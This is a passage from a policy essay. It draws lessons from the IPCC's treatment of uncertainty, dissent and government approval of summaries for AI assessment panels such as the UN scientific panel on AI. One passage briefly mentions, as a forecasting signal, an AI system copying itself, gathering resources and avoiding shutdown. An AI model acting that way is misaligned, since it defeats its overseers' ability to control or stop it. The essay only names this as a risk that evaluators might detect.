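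*A closer look at the IPCC report* (January 2008), by Solomon, Alley and three other scientists who had worked on the 2007 report, replied that several of these statements were misleading and pointed to the written warnings about ice flow in the summary. *Response*, by Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008), answered that readers notice numbers in a prominent table and often ignore the qualifications, and that people were already citing 59 cm as the maximum. The IPCC had disclosed the problem, as Solomon and her colleagues said, but Oppenheimer's group was right that the warning needed to be in the same place as the range.

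It is less clear that pressure to agree caused the omission. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) draws on IPCC documents and interviews with people involved. The interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. They named the new observations as the main cause, and the study found that new writing teams and a new chapter structure had made these harder to handle. Other IPCC authors had faced wide disagreement about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and had published the full range of estimates. People may not notice pressure to agree, or may not admit to it. Still, the interviews are some evidence against it, because Oppenheimer was a co-author and they weaken his own earlier explanation. The ice-sheet authors seem mainly to have lacked an agreed way to present a danger they could not quantify.

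Judith Curry, a climate scientist who has often criticised the IPCC for overstating its certainty, drew a similar lesson from the case. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012), she wanted the authors to include the full range of plausible scenarios, even rough calculations, and to judge their likelihood where possible. She also wanted each report to state where uncertainty had grown since the last one. An AI panel that reports every year could easily do that by including a short list of the findings in which its confidence had risen or fallen.

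### How the IPCC showed the same risk in 2021

The IPCC took two more reports to find a better format. In 2013 it gave a likely range for sea-level rise and added that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could push the rise above that range, though probably by no more than several tenths of a metre. The 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* put a number on the extreme case. It gives a likely rise by 2100 of 63 to 101 cm under very high emissions, with medium confidence, and says in the next sentence that a rise approaching two metres "cannot be ruled out", with low confidence. A chart shows this case as a dashed line, well above the shaded ranges for other scenarios.

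The new format reports what most of the evidence supports separately from what a smaller and shakier part of it suggests, so assessors don't have to wait for agreement or average everything together. Waiting might not have helped much. *Evolving Understanding of Antarctic Ice-Sheet Physics and Ambiguity in Probabilistic Sea-Level Projections* (Kopp, DeConto and colleagues, 2017) examined two ways in which ice shelves and cliffs might collapse. Including them could greatly raise projections for the years after 2050 under high emissions. But different processes dominate today's ice loss, which showed little correlation with projected losses late in the century. AI assessors may face the same difficulty if tests on today's models reveal little about the behaviour of much more capable ones.

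The IPCC calls the two-metre case a "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcome, a label it uses when the probability is low "or not well known". Readers will reasonably take "low-likelihood" to mean that scientists have found the outcome improbable, when they may only have been unable to estimate its probability. It would be dangerous for an AI panel to copy this label for loss of control, because the panel would appear to have settled a question on which its own members disagree. The label "high impact, probability disputed" would be more accurate.

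### Do scientists err on the side of least drama?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued more broadly in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists are biased towards less alarming predictions, even though critics often accuse them of alarmism. They called this "erring on the side of least drama". Their evidence came partly from studies that compared projections with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated at least some important effects of warming. The rest came from cases, including the West Antarctic ice sheet and the loss of ozone over the Arctic. They suggested that the bias comes from professional culture, because scientists value restraint and dispassion, so dramatic results make them uneasy and they require stronger evidence before publishing them.

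The Antarctic ozone hole fits this idea. Most researchers had discounted chemical reactions on the surfaces of particles, and almost all models left them out until British researchers reported the hole in 1985. The reactions turned out to explain the damage. Oppenheimer and colleagues noted that some scientists had worried about these reactions earlier, but that the assessments had played the problem down. The climate scientist James Hansen described similar caution about sea level from his own experience, and warned that "we may rue reticence" if it locks in future disasters (Hansen 2007).

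These examples show that such caution exists, but not how common it is. Brysse and colleagues chose cases where scientists had been too cautious, and a fair test would count the errors in both directions across all the projections in an assessment. The 2007 IPCC assessment's error about Himalayan glaciers, for example, was on the dramatic side. The ice-sheet case is also not fully independent support, because three of the paper's four authors also wrote the interview study. The interviewees in that study mainly blamed new data. Brysse and colleagues called for more work to identify the tendency.

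For these reasons, an AI panel shouldn't add a margin to its estimates to make up for supposed caution. The pressures on AI researchers are also more mixed. Some of the best-known have publicly warned of catastrophe and would find it awkward to tone down that warning. Others have a reputation for criticising hype. Developers may gain from claims that their models are powerful and from claims that they are safe. A panel's chapters could therefore lean towards alarm or reassurance depending on who wrote them.

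### Words for probability and confidence

The IPCC asks its authors to describe uncertainty with fixed terms on two scales. The likelihood scale applies when they can estimate a probability.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | More than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
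| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale has five levels (very low, low, medium, high and very high) and no percentages. Authors choose a level by judging both whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high. They can use the confidence and likelihood scales together. For example, the 2021 sea-level range is a likely range given with medium confidence.

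Combining evidence and agreement in one word loses information. "Medium confidence" can mean that the few existing studies agree, or that many good studies conflict. In the first case a government might pay for more research, and in the second it needs to know what the two sides say. Both cases are common in AI, so a panel should report evidence and agreement separately, which takes only a few extra words.

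Readers also misunderstand the likelihood terms. In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por published an experiment in which 223 volunteers read sentences from the 2007 IPCC report containing terms such as "very likely" and "unlikely", and gave the probability they thought each sentence conveyed. Some volunteers could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, but their answers still differed a good deal from it. Others saw the numbers printed beside the words, and their answers were closer to the IPCC's definitions.

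In 2014, Budescu and colleagues published a much larger repeat of the work, with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A finding that the IPCC called "very likely", meaning at least 90%, therefore sounded considerably less certain than it was meant to, and a "very unlikely" outcome sounded more likely. Adding the numbers to the sentence again brought people's readings closer to the definitions, though many still fell outside them.

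The participants were members of the public, and officials who use IPCC reports every year may do better. But few ministers have long experience of reading AI assessments, so it is safer to print "very likely (at least 90%)" each time. The IPCC still puts most of the numbers in a note.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could gain even more from fixed terms for uncertainty. In the executive summary of its preliminary report, the panel writes that AI "may have reduced" the work of screening scientific literature by roughly 60% in some research settings. On the same page, it writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel uses "may" both for a result that researchers measured and for a forecast with no stated probability. Readers can't tell from the wording whether the panel thinks the chance of catastrophe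 is one in a thousand or one in three.

### When an average hides a split

Fixed terms help only if the authors broadly agree on the probability. On a hypothetical panel of 40, the size of the UN's, 30 members might put the chance of some serious AI accident in the next ten years at 1%, while the other 10 put it at 20%.

If 30 members of a 40-member panel estimate a probability of 1% and the other 10 estimate 20%, the median is 1%, because the two middle estimates both come from the larger group. The mean is (30 × 1% + 10 × 20%) / 40, or 5.75%, which no member believes. Some forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a probability of about 2.2%. All three calculations are correct, but the largest result is nearly six times the smallest, and a reader couldn't tell from any of them that the panel is split into two groups.

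The choice of average can also change what the panel publishes. If silence would again be twenty times worse than a false alarm, the threshold for issuing a warning is just under 5%. The panel would issue one if it used the mean, but not if it used the median or the average of the odds. A secretariat that picks the method after seeing the answers is in effect deciding whether the panel issues a warning.

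A range of 1% to 20% is better than any single number, but it doesn't show how many members hold each view. The range would be the same if 39 members had said 20% and one had said 1%. The simplest honest statement is that 30 of the 40 members put the risk at about 1% and 10 put it at about 20%, followed by the main reason they differ. For example, the 10 might expect companies to give AI agents control of power grids, while the 30 do not. Governments could then watch whether companies do so.

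Real disagreements about AI can be wider than this. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a project with 11 people sceptical of existential risk from AI and 11 worried about it. After weeks of exchanging arguments, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1%, and the median worried participant put it at about 20%. The discussion had hardly reduced the gap. The participants did identify events before 2030 that would change some minds, such as an independent evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. For a government, a list of such events may be more useful than the probabilities. However, the organisers picked the participants because they disagreed, so the project does not show how AI experts in general are divided.

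### Asking experts in a structured way

Oppenheimer suggested expert elicitation for the ice sheets in 2007. In a structured elicitation, the organisers write a precise question, such as how much ice West Antarctica will lose by 2100 at a given level of warming. Each expert answers privately with a best estimate and a range. The experts then explain their reasoning to one another and may revise their answers. The organisers publish the spread of answers as well as a combined figure. In some versions, they also set test questions whose answers they know, and give more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well.

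Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, including Oppenheimer, used this method with 22 ice-sheet specialists and published the results in 2019. They concluded that sea level could plausibly rise by more than two metres by 2100 under high warming. The IPCC drew on this work for its low-confidence case in 2021. The elicitation gave the IPCC a published source for a possibility that the models could not represent, though it added no new evidence about the ice. In 2007 the IPCC had left rapid ice flow out of its range, citing the lack of a basis in the literature as one reason.

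Elicitation works less well when the question is vague or the experts have had little feedback on their past judgements, and both are common with AI. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance of the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one, so either the wording influenced the answers or the two groups happened to differ. A panel should therefore test its questions on a few outsiders first and ask about events that someone could later verify.

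Good test questions would also be hard to find. An expert who forecasts next year's AI test scores well has shown some skill, but it may not carry over to forecasting rare catastrophes. An AI panel would get the most reliable results by eliciting forecasts for the next one to three years, which it can soon check. For longer periods, it should publish the individual estimates, without names if necessary, rather than combine them.

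### Minority statements and named dissents

Numbers don't suit every disagreement. If two groups differ over how to define loss of control, or over whether a chapter is too gloomy, they need to explain their positions in words. The ozone technology panel has a rule that its reports aim for consensus but must reflect minority views "appropriately". That word leaves authors a lot of discretion, but a member in the minority can still cite the rule.

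A dissent is more useful to readers if it is signed, because they can check the dissenter's expertise and interests and see later whether he was right. But signing also makes dissent riskier. Company employees may hesitate to anger their employers, and a scientist in an authoritarian country might not dare to contradict the official line. A panel could let members choose between named and anonymous statements, provided that the co-chairs knew who had written the anonymous ones.

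Dissents also tend to disappear when someone shortens a report. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies concluded in a secret assessment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its disagreement in the document, but the version released to the public that month left out the bureau's objection to the main conclusion. Inspectors later found no active programme. In a scientific assessment, a dissent on a headline finding therefore belongs in the summary for policymakers, which is all that most decision-makers read.

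| Method | What readers learn | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Range | How far estimates differ | It hides how many experts hold each view, and may exclude what the models leave out |
| Separate low-confidence case | That an extreme outcome is possible, and how weak the evidence is | Readers may take low confidence to mean low probability |
| Minority statement | What the smaller group thinks and why | The majority may water it down |
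| Named dissent | Who disagrees, and so what they know and whom they work for | Members with vulnerable jobs stay silent |
| Structured elicitation | The full spread of individual estimates | Wording and the choice of experts can change the result |

The methods work best together. A panel might collect private estimates before discussion, publish their spread beside the finding, and invite a short statement from any group whose view the text does not represent. If members explained any large change from their private estimates, the panel could also tell whether argument had persuaded them or they had merely grown tired of disagreeing.

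### How the two AI assessments have recorded dissent

The first edition of the Safety Report set a good example. Before publishing the interim version in May 2024, Bengio and the secretariat sent a near-final draft to the expert advisory panel, whose 32 members came from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Members who still disagreed could have their views noted. One member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland's national science funder, objected that the tone was "excessively negative" and could give the impression that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He feared this would weaken the report's influence on policymakers. In a second note, he called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission, and asked for more on how generative AI affects education, information and democracy.

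Both notes appear under his name near the end of the report. Publishing them did the chair little harm. A reader who shares Seoighe's worry learns that someone raised it, and can see that 31 other advisers did not record the same objection. The notes would have been more useful with a reply from the authors, since a reader can't tell whether they considered and rejected his point about tone or ran out of time.

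The advisers' notes did not show the larger disagreements among the experts. Bengio and his co-authors wrote that they continued to disagree on questions "minor and major". Some experts thought a slowdown in progress by far the most likely, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. This passage fits the UK government's description of the report as highlighting areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent", but the report did not give the number of experts on each side or any probabilities. Progress since then has gone against those who expected a slowdown, and readers cannot tell from the report who they were or how many there were.

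The later editions mainly describe disputes in the running text. The January 2025 edition reported that expert opinion varied greatly on the chance of losing control of AI within several years. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. This summary names the main positions fairly and is much better than a vague consensus, but "some" could again mean three people or half the field. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content of the 2026 edition, so they would not need any government's permission to add the number of experts holding each view, or a page of signed dissents, to the next one.

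The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI set itself a higher standard and has so far met only part of it. It describes its task as documenting "consensus and disagreements", but in its disclaimer it claims only a "broad consensus", to which members give "their broad, but not unilateral, agreement". ("Unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous".) The disclaimer protects members who have doubts, but because it applies equally to every sentence, a government can't tell whether two members or fifteen doubted the finding on loss of control.

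The panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs and on the risk of engineered pandemics. It also explains that forecasts of economic growth differ because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create. Readers need this kind of explanation, and the panel could provide it for the other topics too. But most of the list concerns missing evidence, which is a different problem from experts disagreeing about how to interpret the same evidence.

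The panel turned a possible conflict in the evidence into a single finding. It reports that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be true, but the American figure covers only young workers, so part of the gap may come from whom the researchers counted and how. A panel that documents disagreements would have mentioned both explanations.

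Tucker and colleagues asked the panel in July to publish the level of agreement it counts as consensus and its method for handling minority positions. They also wanted it to use calibrated language and to set out competing views, with the basis for each. The panel has the power to do all of this itself. It could poll its 40 members once, in confidence, and report how many agree with each main finding.

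### Would an official consensus silence dissent?

Some critics would object that better record-keeping doesn't address the main problem. They fear that once the UN has published "the scientific consensus" on AI, research funders and regulators will treat anyone who disagrees as a crank. The field is young, and its majority could easily be wrong. The people who choose the panel's members also choose, in effect, which views count as mainstream. O'Reilly and colleagues cite an earlier study that likened IPCC writing groups to an enclave that tends to unite against criticism.

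Velasco and colleagues defend such bodies with an argument from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, that innovations take hold only once scientists agree on what they mean and how to apply them. That agreement then gives governments a common basis for cooperation. But Kuhn's work also supports the critics' fear, because he described how scientists who share a framework can ignore or resist results that do not fit it, sometimes for decades.

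A more practical reply is that governments will take scientific advice on AI whether or not a panel exists. Without one, each government can choose experts who tell it what it wants to hear, and it has no particular reason to listen to dissenters. A published assessment at least gives dissenters a text to criticise. Tucker and colleagues published their criticism of the UN panel's report within a week or so of its release. The panel could not have stopped them, because it doesn't fund research or control any journal.

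The ice-sheet case partly supports both the critics and the defenders. The IPCC did not suppress Oppenheimer, who published his critique in a leading journal the same year and kept working with the panel. But the IPCC took 14 years to give the extreme case its own number in the summary, and until 2013 officials planning sea walls had a table whose highest figure was 59 cm. A delay like that would matter far more for AI. The risk that governments hear dissenters too late therefore seems greater than the risk that dissenters are silenced, and an annual report with a place for dissent would reduce the risk of delay.

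A panel can also give dissent too much room. Industries that face regulation have often paid for research that makes settled science look doubtful, and giving every objection equal space would make this easy. Oppenheimer told Peck that he fully expected opponents of climate policy to exploit any uncertainty the IPCC admitted, but that scientists could not let this paralyse them. To limit the damage, a panel could require every dissent to cite evidence and keep to a fixed length. It could also print the number of members who support the dissent, disclose their relevant interests, and let the other authors reply in the same space. Readers could then distinguish a weak argument from one member from a strong argument backed by ten.

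## Deciding what governments may change in the text

A government that expects to negotiate on the basis of an assessment will care about its exact wording. At the IPCC, which has the longest record of letting governments approve the text, authors can stop governments from adding false statements to the summary but not from removing true ones.

### How the IPCC approves a summary

The elected co-chairs of each working group are responsible for drafting its summary. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), experts and governments comment on the first version while they review the second draft of the full report. Governments alone then comment on a final draft. In *The Politics of Approval*, a study based on interviews and her observation of sessions, Hughes (2024) reports that the authors have about two weeks to revise this draft. Delegates often receive the revised text only a day, or even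 an hour, before the session opens. The co-chairs plan this timing carefully, because delegates who get the text early have longer to prepare objections, and those who get it late are annoyed when the session starts.

A session normally lasts about five days. Staff project the summary on a screen and highlight the passage under discussion. Its authors sit beside the chair and explain the evidence for it. Delegates ask questions or object, the chair presses them to propose exact words, and the authors say whether each proposal agrees with the underlying chapter. The sentence stands once nobody else asks to speak. The introduction can take several hours because delegates need no technical knowledge to have an opinion on it.

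If the plenary cannot agree, the chair sends the dispute to a smaller meeting. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, distinguish two kinds. A contact group has its own room and two neutral chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and may last for days. A huddle is an informal conversation at the back of the hall or in a corridor. Delegates in these meetings sometimes send a photograph of the proposed wording to their capital and wait for instructions. Any agreement goes back to the plenary, where a government that did not attend the smaller meeting can reopen it.

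The authors' main power is to refuse wording that the chapters do not support. Governments can't easily override them without damaging the IPCC's reputation. But sometimes no wording satisfies both the authors and every government. The rules then allow a footnote that records the differing views, though governments dislike being named in one and usually ask for a note in the minutes instead. The other option is to delete the passage. The authors' right to insist on accuracy doesn't prevent this, because leaving a sentence out adds nothing false to the summary.

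In the Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Chris Field, a US ecologist who co-chaired the working group on impacts, said scientists have a two-way valve that lets them move findings into or out of the summary, while governments have a one-way valve that only lets them move findings out. Governments do ask for additions, and the authors often agree, but no government can insist on one.

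The authors can also threaten to resign. When governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from another IPCC summary in 2014, the philosopher John Broome and some fellow authors said they would resign. The delegates became more cooperative and reached agreement the next day. Such a threat probably works only if authors use it rarely.

After approving the summary, governments accept the full report, including its chapters and longer technical summary. Acceptance means that they consider the report comprehensive, objective and balanced, but have not discussed it line by line (IPCC, 2024). Governments therefore have no opportunity to rewrite the chapters, and the cover must say that they have accepted the report "but not approved in detail". The authors must then edit the chapters wherever they conflict with the approved summary. In 1996, such edits caused one of the worst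 disputes in the IPCC's history.

### The chapter that changed after Madrid

In November 1995, governments met in Madrid to approve the summary of the IPCC's second report on climate science. The most contested finding was that humans were already affecting the climate. Hughes reports that the Saudi delegation missed the small meeting where authors and other governments worked out the text, then objected to it in plenary. When Ben Santer, the lead author, protested, the Saudi delegate Mohammad Al Sabban told him that his job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection when it risked being the only country named in a footnote. The governments agreed that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate".

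Santer then revised his chapter to reflect the discussion in Madrid and earlier review comments. The report came out in mid-1996. On 12 June Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". He said that someone had changed or removed more than 15 passages after the scientists had accepted the text. One had stated that no study cited in the chapter showed clear evidence that greenhouse gases had caused the observed changes. An industry lobby group, the Global Climate Coalition, accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing".

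Santer and some 40 colleagues replied that the IPCC's rules required authors to respond to comments, and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. Santer had dropped a concluding summary because no other chapter had one. Critics pointed out that before the Madrid session, the US State Department had asked the IPCC to have authors revise their chapters after the discussion there. The request was close to what the procedure required, since the summary and the chapters had to agree, but it also looked like political direction.

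Seitz had not helped write the report, and later evidence strongly supported its conclusion. His attack worked because readers had no official list of the changes or the reasons for them. Paul Edwards, a historian, and Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist who had worked on IPCC reports, studied the episode and found that the rules were unclear about when authors had to stop revising. Even a reader wary of Schneider's IPCC work could accept that finding.

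The current rules deal with most of this. After the text is accepted, authors may make only grammatical or minor editorial changes and changes needed to keep it consistent with the summary. They must give governments a written list of the consistency changes. An AI panel whose reports did not need government approval would still need a similar rule, because its authors would also revise chapters late, for instance when a company disputes a test result. The panel could guard against accusations of secret edits by publishing the version it sent to reviewers and a list of later changes.

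### What governments changed in Berlin

The most detailed public record of an approval session concerns the IPCC's 2014 report on limiting emissions. Delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin that April. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) describes the debate on many individual sentences, several of which changed considerably.

| Draft | Final text | Effect |
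|---|---|---|
| Emissions rose faster in 2000–2010 than in each of the three previous decades | Emissions kept rising from 1970 to 2010, with larger increases towards the end | Vaguer, although the next sentence gives growth rates of 2.2% and 1.3% a year |
| Burning fossil fuels caused 80% of the growth in emissions in 2000–2010 | Fossil fuels and industrial processes caused about 78% of the growth in 1970–2010, and a similar share in 2000–2010 | Little information lost, but less emphasis on the recent decade |
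| More than half of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1750, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, came in the last 40 years | About half came in the last 40 years | Less precise |
| Energy supply and industry caused about 75% of the growth in 2000–2010 | Energy supply caused 47%, industry 30%, transport 11% and buildings 3% | More precise |
| Keeping greenhouse gases to about 450 parts per million would mean cutting emissions by 40–70% by 2050 | The same figure, with figures for two less strict limits added | More complete, although several developing countries wanted the figure removed |

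Saudi Arabia wanted to remove the reference to fossil fuels from the second sentence. Pachauri, who still chaired the IPCC, warned that suppressing a fact would be a "dereliction of the IPCC's responsibility" and would itself make headlines. The reference stayed. Governments mostly changed what these sentences emphasized and kept the facts.

The argument over how to group countries ended differently. The authors had charted emissions for four groups of countries, from low-income to high-income, using World Bank categories. Climate negotiators had long used a simpler division, in which developed countries had to cut their emissions first. In 2014 that division was in dispute as they worked on what became the Paris Agreement. The charts would have drawn attention to the rapid growth of emissions in upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China.

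A contact group argued for three days about the charts, which grouped countries by income. The authors said that researchers commonly used income groups, and that income explained more about a country's emissions than any other indicator they had assessed. Several developing countries replied that sorting countries by income at a single date biased the results and left out history. They proposed grouping countries by region, or as developed and developing, and some suggested that the authors had manipulated the science for political purposes. The authors objected that the proposed groupings would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions remained low. On the last day the authors offered to remove the word "income" from everything except a footnote about method, but some countries still refused.

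Ottmar Edenhofer, a German economist who co-chaired the working group, then proposed deleting the charts, and the plenary agreed. This removed three figures and one panel of a fourth. The contact group could not agree on new wording for the related text, so it was deleted too. Some governments wanted to keep two references to the chapters that used the income groups, but China, India, Saudi Arabia and others objected, and the plenary dropped the references. Saudi Arabia still put on record its reservations about income groups in the full report, according to the IPCC's minutes.

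### Three readings of the dispute

Less than three months later, people who had worked on the report published three articles about it in *Science*. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) introduced the articles to a wider audience. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi suggested giving more prominence to the chapters and technical summaries, which governments are less likely to water down. Victor told National Geographic (2014) that ideally there would be "a firmer separation between the diplomats and the scientists".

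Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha took almost the opposite view. They called the grouping of countries "perhaps the single most contentious issue" because it affected what each country might have to promise in the new agreement. A chart could therefore have political consequences whatever its authors intended. They wanted authors to work more closely with governments and learn to anticipate how each side would read the data.

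Edenhofer and his colleague Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers, who show where each route leads, and governments to navigators, who choose one. In *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), a statement from PIK, his research institute in Potsdam, Edenhofer answered "no" when asked whether the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. He thought the main difficulty was separating facts from values, and that procedural changes would not solve it. He warned that the IPCC would become less relevant if it could not find a way to assess climate policies in approved summaries.

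Dubash and his colleagues best explain why the dispute arose. Several ways of grouping countries were accurate, but each led readers to a different conclusion about who should act. Their remedy might not have saved the charts, because governments also deleted a chart by region that was already in the draft. Victor's remedy partly succeeded, because the deleted material survived in the technical summary and the chapters, where any negotiator could find it. An AI assessment could face the same dispute over a chart of computing power by country, since governments already argue about who may buy advanced chips. The assessment would benefit from a second document, written for general readers, that no government can edit.

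### Counting the changes

Berlin was an unusually bitter session, so it is a poor guide to what governments normally do. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared the drafts that governments received for written comments with the final versions, for all eight summaries from the IPCC's reports of 2007 and 2013–14. Every summary grew, by between 17% and 53%. The later four grew from an average of about 8,300 words to 10,500.

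Mach and colleagues also divided the number of words deleted from each summary by the number added. The ratio was between 0.07 and 0.17 for six of the summaries. It was 0.33 for the Berlin summary and 0.47 for the 2007 summary on the impacts of climate change, both negotiated in very tense sessions. At the 2007 session, a lead author reportedly walked out after China and Saudi Arabia got a statement's certainty lowered, though accounts differ. In Berlin, the section on international cooperation shrank from 677 to 233 words, a loss of 66%. Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist who had helped draft it, put the loss at almost 75%.

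The researchers classified all 886 changes to one summary, that of the 2014 report on impacts. The authors had made 598 of them before the session began, in response to written comments, and the plenary made the other 288. The researchers gave each change up to two purposes, and the main purposes included the following.

| Purpose of the change | Share before the session | Share in the plenary |
|---|---|---|
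| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| More complete examples | 8% | 15% |
| Relevance to policy | 6% | 15% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| How strongly the text qualifies a claim | 5% | 6% |

About two-thirds of the changes therefore came from an exchange of written comments in which no one had a veto. The plenary did some things better than the written round, especially adding examples and policy-relevant points. Field, who co-wrote the study, called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*.

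The study is the best evidence available, but it probably makes the process look better than it was. Three of its four authors, including Field, had edited the report whose changes they classified. Having edited the report helped them explain why each change was made, but it also gave them a reason to see the changes as improvements. The categories don't show which government asked for a change, or whether the change strengthened or weakened a finding. Someone who softened a sentence at a government's request might have recorded the change under "emphasis" or even "clarity".

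The comparison by Mach and colleagues also misses any findings that IPCC authors remove before governments receive the draft. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes the IPCC process as scientifically independent except in its final stage. But De Pryck and Hulme note that authors look through the written comments for passages that some government will never accept, and may censor themselves before the session.

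Sensitive findings often survive government approval. In 2013 the IPCC's authors wanted to report that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide humans have ever emitted. This implies a fixed "carbon budget" for any temperature limit. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the emphasis on total emissions. According to *Changing climate change*, the authors had expected this because of rumours and review comments, so they had made sure beforehand that they could support each sentence in the chapter. The passage was among the last that governments approved, and by then it had grown from 145 to 275 words.

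Good chairing also seems to matter. In 2014 governments deleted one summary's box on the climate convention's aim of preventing dangerous warming. Earlier that year they had approved a similar box in another summary and made it a third longer. The two boxes covered nearly the same subject, so the different outcomes probably came from how the sessions went.

### More recent sessions

The summaries have continued to grow. Hughes reports that the 2022 summary on limiting emissions grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, making it the longest the IPCC had produced. She suspects that some governments wanted it to be long because ministers and journalists make less use of a summary they can't take in quickly. Her evidence doesn't establish that motive, and many small requests for additions could have had the same result.

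In March 2023 governments met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the summary of a report that combined the findings of the whole cycle. The authors had taken much of the draft word for word from reports that governments had already approved or accepted. As the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) explains, delegates still had to agree on which findings were most important. The session finished two days late.

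News reports afterwards accused governments of weakening the text. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* cites the journalist Ajit Niranjan, who wrote that Finland had wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but that the line was left out after Saudi Arabia objected. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* describes reports that some changes directly contradicted the scientific evidence. That would be a serious failure, since the authors are there to prevent such changes. The Finnish example is milder, because although a blunt sentence was lost, the approved summary still says that existing fossil fuel infrastructure, without further controls, would emit more carbon dioxide than a limit of 1.5°C allows.

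### How IPBES and the ozone scientists finish their summaries

IPBES follows the IPCC's model but does the work in a different order. Under its guide to producing assessments, delegates normally go through the entire summary line by line in a contact group, and the plenary then considers the result with the assessment's co-chairs and some of its experts present. IPBES says the authors then edit the chapters to match the summary. The IPCC uses contact groups mainly for passages that have already caused disagreement. Reporters who name countries in their accounts of IPCC plenaries do not name them in accounts of contact groups. If the same custom applies at IPBES, outsiders will find it harder to learn which government asked for a change.

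For the ozone science panel's recent assessments, the lead authors, reviewers and other invited scientists have met for about a week in the Swiss village of Les Diablerets. They discuss the reviewers' comments on the chapters and go through the executive summary together until they agree on it. The panel then sends the finished assessment to the parties to the Montreal Protocol, who can ask questions about it but can't alter it.

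This meeting has one of the benefits of an IPCC session, because a roomful of informed people has to be satisfied with each sentence. It gives the ozone scientists less practice in explaining their findings to officials, but they also need less, since negotiators under the protocol have worked with the same experts for decades. An AI panel that holds a similar meeting should invite a few officials who know nothing about the draft and ask them to explain each headline finding in their own words.

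### Does approval stop governments from disowning the findings?

The main argument for government approval is that it gives governments ownership of the findings, which makes them harder to disown. Pachauri told a UN summit in 2009 that all the world's governments had approved the IPCC's last report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". The argument is plausible, and many people who have taken part in approval sessions believe it.

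Governments can approve a report's summary without committing themselves to the report. The clearest example is the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. When governments approved its summary that October, the United States put a statement in the record that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings. At the climate talks that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. Approval may still have made it harder for them to attack particular findings.

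Many governments also take little part in the process that is supposed to give them ownership. Hughes looked at attendance at five sessions that approved the IPCC's synthesis summaries. Of the 177 countries that came to at least one, 104 sent an average of one delegate, who cannot follow two contact groups at once. Those groups meet in English outside the interpreters' working hours. In the three working-group sessions of 2021 and 2022, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions. When a small country with one delegate approves a summary, it may have done little more than not object.

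Findings can also influence courts and governments without line-by-line approval. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered its government to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. It relied partly on the IPCC's 2007 report, which gave a range of 25–40% for developed countries in a chapter box that governments had accepted but not approved in detail. Hughes describes negotiators using the same box in Bali in 2007. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have acted on ozone assessments that they never approved at all.

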